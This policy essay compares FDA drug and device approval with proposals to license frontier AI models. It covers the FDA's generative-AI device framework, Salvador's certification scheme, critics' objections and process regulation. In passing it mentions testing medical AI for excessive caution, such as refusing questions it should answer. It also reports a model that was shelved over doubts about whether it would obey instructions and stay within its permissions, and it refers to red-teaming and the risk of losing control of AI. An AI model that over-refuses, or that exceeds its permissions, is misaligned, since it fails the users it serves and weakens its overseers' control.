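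The FDA starts from the premise that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, MedTech Dive reports. The agency proposes to judge the risk of each function on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving general information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting with or without a clinician's supervision. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

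Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of low and high risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. The FDA also wants to consider how a long conversation may drift from information towards instructions.

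In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the two scales with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, because a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when nobody checks it. But neither scale measures how often the device is wrong. Like the software standard, the grid assumes a failure and covers only what would follow. The error rate is measured later, in testing, and the FDA would require more evidence for riskier functions.

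That testing would resemble the way a profession qualifies its members. A medical exam cannot include every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a sample of skills and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. For software, the FDA calls this a "competency-based" approach. Developers would first run large sets of test cases covering ten areas, including clinical knowledge, recognition of emergencies, and performance across different groups of patients. In one area, they would test for variable outputs by repeating the same question, rewording it, changing the order of the information and extending the conversation.

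Excessive caution would also count as a failure, so a developer could not pass by making its software tell everyone to go to hospital. A device could also lose marks for refusing questions it should answer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that sending too many people for urgent care can cause unnecessary treatment and anxiety, while sending too few can delay care they need.

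The second stage would check the device in more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden
- testing it with actors who play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its answers in real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial

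The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. It would test the finished product, not the underlying model alone, although model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models.

### What the proposal leaves unsettled

IDx-DR had to reach 85% sensitivity, but the FDA has not explained how a developer should choose an equivalent figure for free-text output. Lenz considers this a basic gap because a test needs a pass mark, which should follow from what the developer designed the device to do. The FDA also asks for advice on how large studies should be.

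One option is to compare the device's answers with those of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician. This would avoid demanding perfection, since clinicians make mistakes too, but it would leave the acceptable error rate implicit unless someone measured how often those clinicians were wrong. Digital Health Insights questions how such a standard would fit with legal liability when a device harms a patient.

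The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if products are monitored more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised and has lobbied for this change since 2024, argues that a study before sale covers only one version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz is more doubtful. FDA guidance already allows this approach for some devices, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use it, and it may need additional legal powers for the new monitoring ideas.

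Other legal doubts concern the scope of the FDA's authority. Covington points out that the agency has not explained which generative AI functions count as medical devices, or how its risk grid relates to classes I to III. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. US states license doctors, so a federal test of clinical competence could overlap with state licensing.

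The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they offered competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two risk scales but wants the agency to refine them, warning that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

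### Whether the FDA has authorised a language model

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that were "generative AI-enabled". But the company UpDoc says that its diabetes app, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses language models to talk to patients.

The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan their doctor has set. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app never mentions a language model. The FDA compared the app with an older insulin-dosing system, known as the predicate. It required no clinical study and relied on software documentation and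 tests of whether people could use the app safely. The agency also approved a predetermined change control plan, under which every updated version must pass all its software tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic.

The spokesperson's statement and the company's may both be true if the department counts a device as generative only when the generative part performs the medical function. Either way, the clearance sets no precedent for letting a language model choose a treatment. The model can still cause harm, because a correct formula gives the wrong dose if the model misunderstands a patient's blood sugar reading. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies this as the main remaining risk. The FDA's public summary gives no rate for such errors.

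Two other products come close to showing that the FDA will allow the sale of AI that drafts radiology reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but the software marks suspected abnormalities and does not write reports. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes a "breakthrough" designation that the FDA gave in November 2026 to a product that does draft radiology reports. The designation gives the company closer contact with reviewers and faster review, but not permission to sell the product.

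### Reaching patients before authorisation

Some generative AI devices can reach patients without authorisation through a pilot called TEMPO, which the FDA announced in December 2025. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) explains that companies can ask the agency not to enforce certain rules, including the requirement for authorisation before sale. In return, they collect data on how their devices perform in real use and share it with the FDA.

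FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lists the conditions eligible for the pilot, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety. The exemption applies only to care under ACCESS, a Medicare programme that links payment to patients' results. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the agency expects companies to seek authorisation eventually.

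One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. According to Steptoe, the FDA has never authorised an AI-enabled device for mental health, so patients in this pilot may use one before the FDA has decided what error rate it would accept.

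## The case for licensing frontier models as drugs are licensed

The FDA approved a home HIV test that missed about one infection in twelve, because it judged the test would do more good than harm. Supporters of drug-style licensing want a regulator to judge frontier models in the same way. They argue that variable output should not prevent a model from being licensed. Governments already license products that harm some users, based on evidence of how often the harm occurs. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, but a tester can count how often each kind of answer occurs over many runs, as Cantor and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

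The effects of medicines vary too. The same dose can cure one patient and injure another, and doctors often cannot predict which will happen. Regulators also approve drugs without fully understanding how they work. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about its mechanism. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt 2017) compares complex drugs to "black-box algorithms" for this reason.

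Supporters therefore accept that any model could cause harm. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, assumes that AI will always carry potential harms and asks whether the benefits outweigh them.

### What the proposals would require

*An FDA for Algorithms*, which Tutt wrote five years before ChatGPT, proposes an agency to regulate algorithms in general. Tutt thought criminal law and lawsuits would not deal adequately with the harms that complex algorithms cause. The agency would classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. It would keep the dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use. It could also require disclosures and restrict how people used an algorithm.

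In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. According to the AI Now Institute, he wanted models to pass specific tests before release and independent experts to check "these percentages of performance on question X or Y", which is close to a licence based on measured rates of performance. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which a licence would also depend on how a developer managed risks, handled data and reported incidents.

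In *Safe Before Sale*, a 2023 paper for the UK's Ada Lovelace Institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop applied lessons from the FDA to foundation models. They considered all of the FDA's oversight, from before a product is designed to monitoring after it is sold. They stressed the agency's power to inspect a company's data, processes and systems at will, and its central registry of failures and harms.

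The AI Now Institute would require developers to show the benefits of their products as well as the harms. In drug trials, the regulator and the company agree on an endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug works. The institute thinks AI regulators could use this method to fit the evidence to each use. It is much less sure that the method would work for foundation models, because nobody knows their full range of uses in advance. For these models, it asks for at least clear documentation, including of the training data, so that others can evaluate the products built on them. The institute takes no position on whether the US needs a new AI agency.

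In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, also called for FDA-style approval (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Hinton said on a podcast that convincing the FDA to approve a new drug takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that he wanted at least that kind of requirement for AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) that OpenAI had recently shelved a model because of doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. The business site 虎嗅网 reports in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) that Hinton had come across the idea at a closed briefing for US senators. His main concern is moving the burden of proof from the public to the developer.

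### Salvador's scheme, step by step

The most detailed of these designs is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024). Salvador took most of it from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and some from drug trials. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would examine the model itself, not the products that others build on it. The process has five phases, and a developer needs the regulator's agreement to enter each new one.

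The developer first discusses its plans informally with the regulator, including which features they both expect can be shown to be safe. It then reports how much computation it will use for training. Normally, only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations continue through the process, although the regulator could include a smaller one with an unusual design. This threshold would keep the regulator's caseload small. No model had reached it when Salvador wrote, but Salvador expected later ones to do so.

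Next, the developer applies for permission to train the model. The application describes the model's design, data, training schedule and safety measures, and where the developer plans to deploy it. The developer must also predict the model's abilities at several points during training, with a margin of error, and show that its data centres are secure. Salvador wants approval this early because a trained model can be stolen even if the developer never releases it. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are in effect a single file, and anyone who copies that file has the whole model.

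During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model and compares the results with its predictions. If the model is improving much faster than expected, the regulator can demand tighter security or pause training. Salvador gives the example of a model that, a third of the way through training, already matches the best existing ones. Developers would have a reason to predict accurately, since a forecast that is too high commits them to expensive security and one that is too low risks a pause.

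Meanwhile, the regulator draws up a list of requirements, called the certification basis, for the finished model, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The FAA's requirements for aircraft can be very specific. For instance, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes, and a two-engine aeroplane that has reached 400 feet after take-off must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%. The FAA adds special conditions for new designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them.

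Salvador gives only a few examples of what the list might contain for AI. A model for the general public might need a low enough rate of harmful answers on a standard test of social bias, though Salvador does not say how low. A model that can browse the web might have to follow the files that specify which parts of a website automated visitors may access. Early lists might have to rely more on broad principles, because regulators would have little experience and nobody yet understands the models well.

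Once training ends, the developer runs the experiments, using the techniques that best bring out the model's worst behaviour. The regulator watches some of them and repeats a sample, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones. It has full access to the model and can add private tests. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can submit more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for permission to deploy it in a setting where that requirement does not apply. For example, a model that only trusted employees will use might face fewer requirements about bias.

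A developer that wins approval receives a "model deployment card", which sets out where and how it may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The card may also require outside monitoring or procedures for shutting the model down in an emergency. After release, the developer must report harmful incidents, tell the regulator when it plans to retrain the model to fix a safety problem, and repeat tests as people find ways to make the model more capable. The regulator inspects the developer's sites and can fine the developer or suspend or revoke its certificate. The certificate does not need regular renewal.

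Salvador wants a much lower failure rate than drug regulators accept, because the scheme is meant to prevent large-scale disasters such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. The regulator should have "overwhelming confidence" that the model meets each requirement. Salvador's benchmark is US commercial aviation, which had over ten million flights a year and two deaths from 2010 until the report's publication. That record did not guarantee future safety, and in January 2025 a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people.

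### How a veto changes what firms do

The tests might predict a model's behaviour in real use poorly. Supporters have two further arguments for giving a regulator a veto, and neither depends on accurate prediction.

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can abandon the product, test it further or submit it to the regulator, which then approves or refuses it. The threat of refusal influences the firm well before the regulator decides.

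A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that a developer would earn $1 billion from a new model and thinks there is an 80% chance that it is acceptably safe. Tests that would settle the question cost $50 million. Without a veto, the developer can release the model anyway, and it pays a $100 million fine if the model turns out to be unsafe. With a veto, the regulator approves only models that have passed the tests. The developer's expected earnings are:

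| | Release without testing | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Fine but no veto | $980 million | $930 million |
| Veto | $0 | $750 million |

Without a veto, the developer skips the tests, because even an unsafe model would bring in $900 million after the fine and the developer would release it whatever the tests showed. A veto makes testing the only way to earn anything. A fine could have the same effect, but in this example it would have to exceed $1.25 billion and the developer would have to be certain of paying it. The AI Now Institute argues that real fines are far too small for this and that rich technology firms just budget for them.

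The veto also discourages weak applications. If the developer thought its model had less than a 5% chance of being safe, the tests would cost more than it could expect to earn, so it would abandon the model before submitting it to the regulator.

Competition strengthens the case, because a developer that stops to test may lose customers to one that does not. Salvador cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. If every developer needs approval, none can get ahead by skipping the required tests. Salvador adds that developers receive most of the rewards of success, while everyone bears the risks of a large-scale failure.

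Developers have an incentive to produce better evidence as long as it makes approval more likely, even if the tests are imperfect.

### How a veto produces knowledge

The second argument is that licensing would help people outside AI companies learn about their models. AI Now Institute draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company will pay for a study if it cannot sell its product without one. Otherwise it has little reason to, because the study might show the product to be useless or dangerous, and good results may also benefit its competitors.

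The FDA then passes on part of what it learns. Companies must submit large amounts of internal documentation, which the agency rewrites for the public. Since 2007, US law has also required the FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs, and companies to share some of their data. A refusal can also be informative if other developers learn what went wrong.

AI developers already test their models before release, often by "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The AI Now Institute objects that the companies choose the methods and measures themselves, and that red-teaming looks for weaknesses without showing whether a product works. A regulator with the power to block a release could require evidence about both the product's weaknesses and whether it works. The institute expects these requirements to build expertise outside the companies, as they did for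 medicines.

How much the public learns would depend on the disclosure rules. Salvador wants strong protection for trade secrets, as the FAA gives to aircraft designs, so under that scheme the regulator might learn much more than outside researchers.

### What supporters have to show

The argument from failure rates answers the objection that nobody can license a product whose output varies. To justify a licence, supporters must also show that a failure rate measured before release is a useful guide to the rate in real use. The regulator must be able to define the uses the licence covers and the failures that count against the system. It also needs evidence of benefit, and AI Now Institute notes that people do not yet agree on what counts as effectiveness for AI.

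The two arguments for a veto need less precision, but they depend partly on a regulator that is willing to refuse a powerful company. The regulator must also be able to tell an informative test from an expensive formality. Otherwise developers would pay for tests only to enter the market, and neither the regulator nor the public would learn much from them.

Finally, the benefits of licensing must outweigh the harm from delay. Salvador concedes that approval could be too burdensome for small firms and that a slow regulator could threaten the US lead in AI. Supporters also disagree about what the regulator should license. Salvador would license the model itself, while the AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods best fit finished applications.

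## The case that drug-style approval does not fit frontier models

Some critics think drug-style approval could not work for frontier models, because AI lacks the conditions that make approval work for medicines. Others think a regulator should not have a veto over new models even if it could use one competently. Carpenter and Ezell focus on feasibility and take no position on whether approval is the best policy, even for medicines.

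"An FDA for AI?" (2024) lists six conditions behind drug approval: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, known harms with usable probability models, testing the regulator can observe, development the regulator can observe, and an industry structure that supports the other five. The paper compares frontier AI with this list, but some of what it found has since changed.

### The product and the firms

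A drug regulator mainly regulates a molecule, which is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, so the agency can pool evidence from thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell found no comparable unit in AI. Developers and customers can change a released model's behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or by connecting it to software that lets it use tools. It is unclear which of these changes creates a new product, or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

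*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) still finds no agreed definition of frontier AI, since some definitions refer only to capability and others also to severe danger to the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes to cover general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition keeps up with progress, but a model's status would depend on what rivals release. That paper also warns against relying on the amount of computation used in training, which Salvador's scheme uses to decide which models need approval.

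Drug companies are easy to identify because they must claim patents and apply to run trials. The leading AI developers were also well known in 2024, but the companies that deployed their models were often different firms with less expertise and little inside information about them. Carpenter and Ezell add that regulation itself makes firms easier to observe by leading them to set up compliance departments that produce records. This has begun to happen for developers. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI.

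### Harms without probabilities

Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often this causes damage and how often the damage leads to a transplant or death. Trials are also large enough to analyse the more common harms with ordinary statistics.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can name the outcomes but not assign probabilities. An insurer can use past fires to estimate how often houses will burn, but it has no such record for a war between two countries that have never fought. Carpenter and Ezell think that some harms from AI may be uncertain in Knight's sense. They also worry about harms that nobody has imagined, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical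 uncertainty".

If a model refuses 3,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, the regulator can use the rule of three to put a bound on how often it would comply with similar requests. That bound does not give the probability that someone will use the model to cause an epidemic, which also depends on how many people try, how skilled they are, what other help they have and how well governments respond.

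Red-teaming can reveal dangerous behaviour without supplying that probability. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators use to see whether an institution could survive a crisis. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers can likewise miss a dangerous scenario that nobody thought of.

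Carpenter and Ezell argue that perhaps the most important obstacle to requiring approval is the poor match between AI evaluation and "the world of large samples and well-defined risks." The other main obstacle is the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing, development and release. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, found little consensus on which harms regulation should address.

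The objection is weaker for everyday failures. Cantor and colleagues could count direct answers to questions about suicide, and Angell and colleagues could estimate how often small models gave rare harmful answers, although it is unclear whether such measurements predict real use. The objection is much stronger against a licence meant to prevent catastrophes, like the one Salvador proposes. Researchers have become better at listing possible catastrophes since 2024, but listing them does not make their probabilities easier to estimate.

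### Observing the tests and the developers

A US drug trial needs the FDA's permission, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually know about it too. Even so, the FDA struggles to make companies finish studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008 that found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further study.

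AI developers can test models on their own computers, and in 2024 they kept inconsistent records and were reluctant to share them. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with US banking, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners. Access has since improved. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) notes that most major developers have joined voluntary testing programmes, some with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But a regulator can have access to a model without seeing all of the developer's test results, including the bad ones.

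A new drug is also difficult to develop and sell in secret, partly because insurers pay only for drugs on their lists. A laboratory might train an AI model without telling anyone, although training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests starting with a duty to notify the government of large training runs, then requiring risk assessments, and perhaps eventually approval. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, objects in TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* that stopping all unlicensed training would take "Orwellian" surveillance. This problem would be smaller while only a few very large data centres could train frontier models, but would grow if training became much cheaper.

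Industry structure also affects how well drug-style approval fits. The drug industry has many firms, but few enough for a regulator to follow, and doctors control who receives most of the riskier products. Carpenter and Ezell thought rising costs might leave AI with a few dominant firms, or better algorithms might allow many small ones to compete. So far, a few firms still lead. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clearly ahead. It also listed Chinese developers of frontier models, whose work a US regulator could not easily inspect.

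Most uses of AI still have no equivalent of the prescribing doctor. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the government might agree on a new regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

### Drug regulation also grew up with its science

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. They point out that drug regulation also began without these conditions. The FDA's veto came decades after the first US drug law and relied on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Cancer researchers did much to develop the trial phases that the FDA adopted. Lighter rules for AI, such as incident reporting, might likewise produce the evidence that an approval system would need.

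Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge two weaknesses in this reply. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and there may not be that much time to develop AI regulation. Society also has to be able to recover from a disaster to learn from it. Congress could tighten drug law after Elixir Sulfanilamide, but the worst harms from AI might create conditions "from which it is hard to escape".

### Why regulators fear approval more than delay

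Even a regulator with good evidence might make bad decisions because of how people judge its mistakes. The victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than the victims of a delay, and Congress can call officials to explain an approval that went wrong. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website critical of the agency, argues that officials therefore try much harder to avoid harmful approvals than harmful delays. The Daily Signal quotes Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, as saying in 1974 that he could not find any case of Congress investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug.

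The same critical page includes a story from Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The FDA still approved the insulin in 1982 after about five months, so the story is better evidence of an incentive to delay than of a long delay. Organised patients can also press for faster approval, as people with AIDS did.

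Viscusi and Zeckhauser express this bias as a formula. Suppose that a patient has a probability *s* of surviving without a drug, which adds *i* through its benefits and subtracts *r* through its side effects. Someone who gives deaths caused by the drug a weight of *w* would judge it by

*s* + *i* − *wr*.

With *w* = 1, a death the drug causes counts the same as a death it prevents. With *w* = 1.5, a drug that saves 15 patients in 100 and kills 10 is rated no better than no treatment, because 1.5 × 10 = 15, even though five more patients would survive with the drug.

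They also argue that the FDA is too averse to uncertain risks. For example, two drugs might each save 12 patients in 100. One is known to kill 10, while the other is equally likely to kill none or 20. At first, both save a net average of two lives per 100 patients. But if early use reveals the second drug's death rate, the regulator can keep it only if it kills nobody. The net average then rises to six lives saved per 100 later patients, compared with two for the first drug.

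For AI, this reasoning favours releasing a model and learning from its use. But it depends on being able to stop that use, and nobody can reliably recall a model once its weights are public or stolen. Supporters of licensing can also reply that developers have the opposite bias, since they earn money from a release and bear only part of the harm.

### What the evidence on drug delays shows

Many drugs once reached patients in Europe before those in the US. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more resources, and the agency accepted target times for its reviews. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002, and attributed about two-thirds of the fall to this law and its renewal.

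Faster access to drugs seems to have done more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper bound, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at about 56,000 years. This is the best evidence here for the critics, because it suggests that the earlier delays led to many more deaths than they prevented.

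Evidence also suggests that rushing drug reviews can be dangerous. Harvard News Office (2008) describes a study in which Carpenter and two colleagues found that many drugs won approval right before a deadline and linked these approvals to more safety problems later. The FDA disputed this, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*. In work published by the Cato Institute, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li estimated that reviews rushed to meet informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths annually. They point out that even an overly cautious agency should not relax its standards only at those times.

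The US has kept its veto over new drugs, but the old gap with Europe has reversed, and the US has lost its reputation for being slower. Among medicines that both the FDA and the EMA approved between 2018 and 2023, the FDA was more than six months ahead for 57% and the EMA for 11%, according to Batscheider, Shlaen and colleagues (2025) in *Comparison Of Approval Dates Of New Substances*. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, which compared only the calendar years of approval from 2013 to 2023, found an average difference of about a month.

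More staff and firm deadlines can evidently speed up an approval system. But the FDA's target for its quicker reviews was still about six months, and Castro notes that AI companies often measure development cycles in months. A review that long could use up much of a model's time at the frontier.

Slow reviews may also discourage companies from developing products. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues found in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* that companies were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where FDA reviews took longer. Some of those diseases may be harder to treat, which could explain part of the difference.

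### Protecting incumbents and helping foreign rivals

In *The Problem with AI Licensing* (Federalist Society, 2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warn that a licensing agency would probably come to serve the leading companies. Those companies would help write the first rules and could favour requirements that smaller rivals struggle to afford. If approval cost $50 million, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.5% of it, while one with $100 million would spend half.

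An approval scheme can exempt smaller developers, as Salvador's threshold is meant to do, but that does not help a new company that wants to compete at the frontier. The AI Now Institute accepts that approval risks regulatory capture and "check-box certification" that distracts from enforcing existing laws. A concentrated industry is easier to supervise, but critics fear that licensing would keep it concentrated.

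Thierer and Chilson also doubt that one agency could have the right expertise. AI poses different risks in transport, policing and music, and existing agencies already know those fields. They would give those agencies more support where there are gaps. This is a good argument against licensing every application, but it applies less to dangers that come from the model itself, such as an ability to find and exploit software flaws.

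They and Castro both expect strict rules to help foreign developers. Companies might move abroad, and Americans could still download capable models released elsewhere. Castro would instead improve cybersecurity and give CAISI more money to test models.

The history of medicines offers some support for drug-style approval of AI. European drug regulators used to be more lenient than the FDA, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved towards American standards. The comparison is limited, because governments can stop drugs at the border much more easily than a file on the internet. Carpenter and Ezell accept that international agreement would matter far more for AI than for medicines.

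### Control over speech

US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government restrictions on speech before anyone hears or reads it. Castro argues that AI models are more like publications than drugs, and that the law normally deals with fraud or defamation after publication. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. It also treats a developer's choice of training data and safeguards as editorial control, which the Supreme Court has protected.

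Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reply that licensing could survive a First Amendment challenge. They think the amendment probably protects text that people use a model to produce, but not the model's weights, which instruct a machine rather than express ideas between people. Courts can still allow a licensing system that restricts speech if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judges, and if the government must justify each refusal.

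Many safety tests judge what a model writes. If a court treated those tests as regulating the content of speech, the government would have to show that they served a compelling interest and were no broader than necessary. Mark and Scher think that preventing biological attacks could meet this standard, but that some courts may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract. They know of no precedent for restricting speech merely because it is misinformation, so a licence that covered misleading political answers would be much harder to defend.

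Castro also fears that officials would use a veto to punish companies or influence their models' outputs. The Center for American Progress argues that the US government gained similar power in 2026 through informal pressure and export controls, without a licensing law. It proposes that Congress set clear procedures, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review of any restriction on a model.

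## The case for regulating how models are made and managed

If nobody can check every answer a model will give, a regulator can instead check the company that makes it. The regulator can ask who tests the model, what the company does when a test goes badly, and whether anyone there can stop a release. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the development and deployment of frontier models can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Medical regulators have used this kind of process regulation for decades, mostly in addition to product approval.

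### Why drug makers cannot rely on testing tablets

Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a manufacturer can test only a few. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of testing 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If all 100 pass, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the defect rate at about 3%, so up to about 60,000 tablets could still be defective. A much tighter bound would require destroying tens of thousands of tablets from every batch.

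The FDA therefore also regulates how companies make drugs, through rules called current good manufacturing practice. These cover raw materials, buildings, equipment calibration, staff training, and how companies investigate problems. Manufacturers can choose their own methods, but "current" means they must keep up with technology, so equipment that was among the best 20 years ago may no longer be good enough.

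The FDA's *21 CFR Part 211 (cGMP)* requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. The unit can also examine production records to make sure staff have fully investigated any errors.

FDA inspectors visit factories around the world. If a company breaks the manufacturing rules, the law treats its drugs as "adulterated", even if nobody has found a defect in them. The agency can then ask a court to let it seize the drugs or to order the company to fix its factory. It usually advises patients to keep taking their medicine, because stopping could be dangerous and the drugs may well be fine.

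### How a manufacturer validates a process

In the 1970s, contaminated bottles of intravenous fluid helped convince regulators that testing finished products was not enough, according to GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012). Manufacturers began to "validate" their processes, typically by making three consecutive full-scale batches that met the standard. Yang objects in *Process Validation* that this leaves the chance of failure in later batches unknown. A simple calculation supports this objection. If each batch fails independently with probability *p*, all three pass with probability (1 − *p*)³, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 63%. Three good batches therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a process in which more than half of batches fail.

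FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), the current guidance, replaced this one-off demonstration with three stages that span the product's life. Suppose a company makes tablets from a mixed powder. In the design stage, it finds out how mixing time and humidity affect the dose in each tablet, and sets limits for both. In the qualification stage, it shows that its actual equipment and staff can stay within those limits and produce good batches. During routine production, it keeps collecting data to catch problems such as a new supplier's powder mixing less evenly. Under the guidance, manufacturers should understand where variation comes from and control it in proportion to the risk.

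Unlike manufacturing tablets, copying an AI model's weights introduces no variation, so any dangerous behaviour comes from the training data, the training method or the safeguards. Rules about design are therefore more relevant to AI than rules about factories.

### The 2026 rules for medical devices

Since the 1990s, the FDA has regulated how companies design medical devices as well as how they manufacture them. The latest version of these rules, the *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, took effect on 2 February 2026. It adopts ISO 13485, the international standard for managing quality in device companies, and requires risk management.

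The new rules also let inspectors read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. The FDA used to exempt these records from inspection so that companies would examine themselves candidly. The FDA's Q&A page, *Quality Management System Regulation*, explains that manufacturers already have to show these records to other regulators, so sharing them with the FDA adds no burden. The agency does not accept a private auditor's certificate in place of its own inspection.

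### The FDA's attempt to vet software companies

In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, to test whether vetting a software company could reduce the review its products needed. The agency thought its ordinary procedures were too slow and rigid for software, which companies update often. pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances* (2022) describes the idea as certifying companies and their internal processes rather than individual devices and apps.

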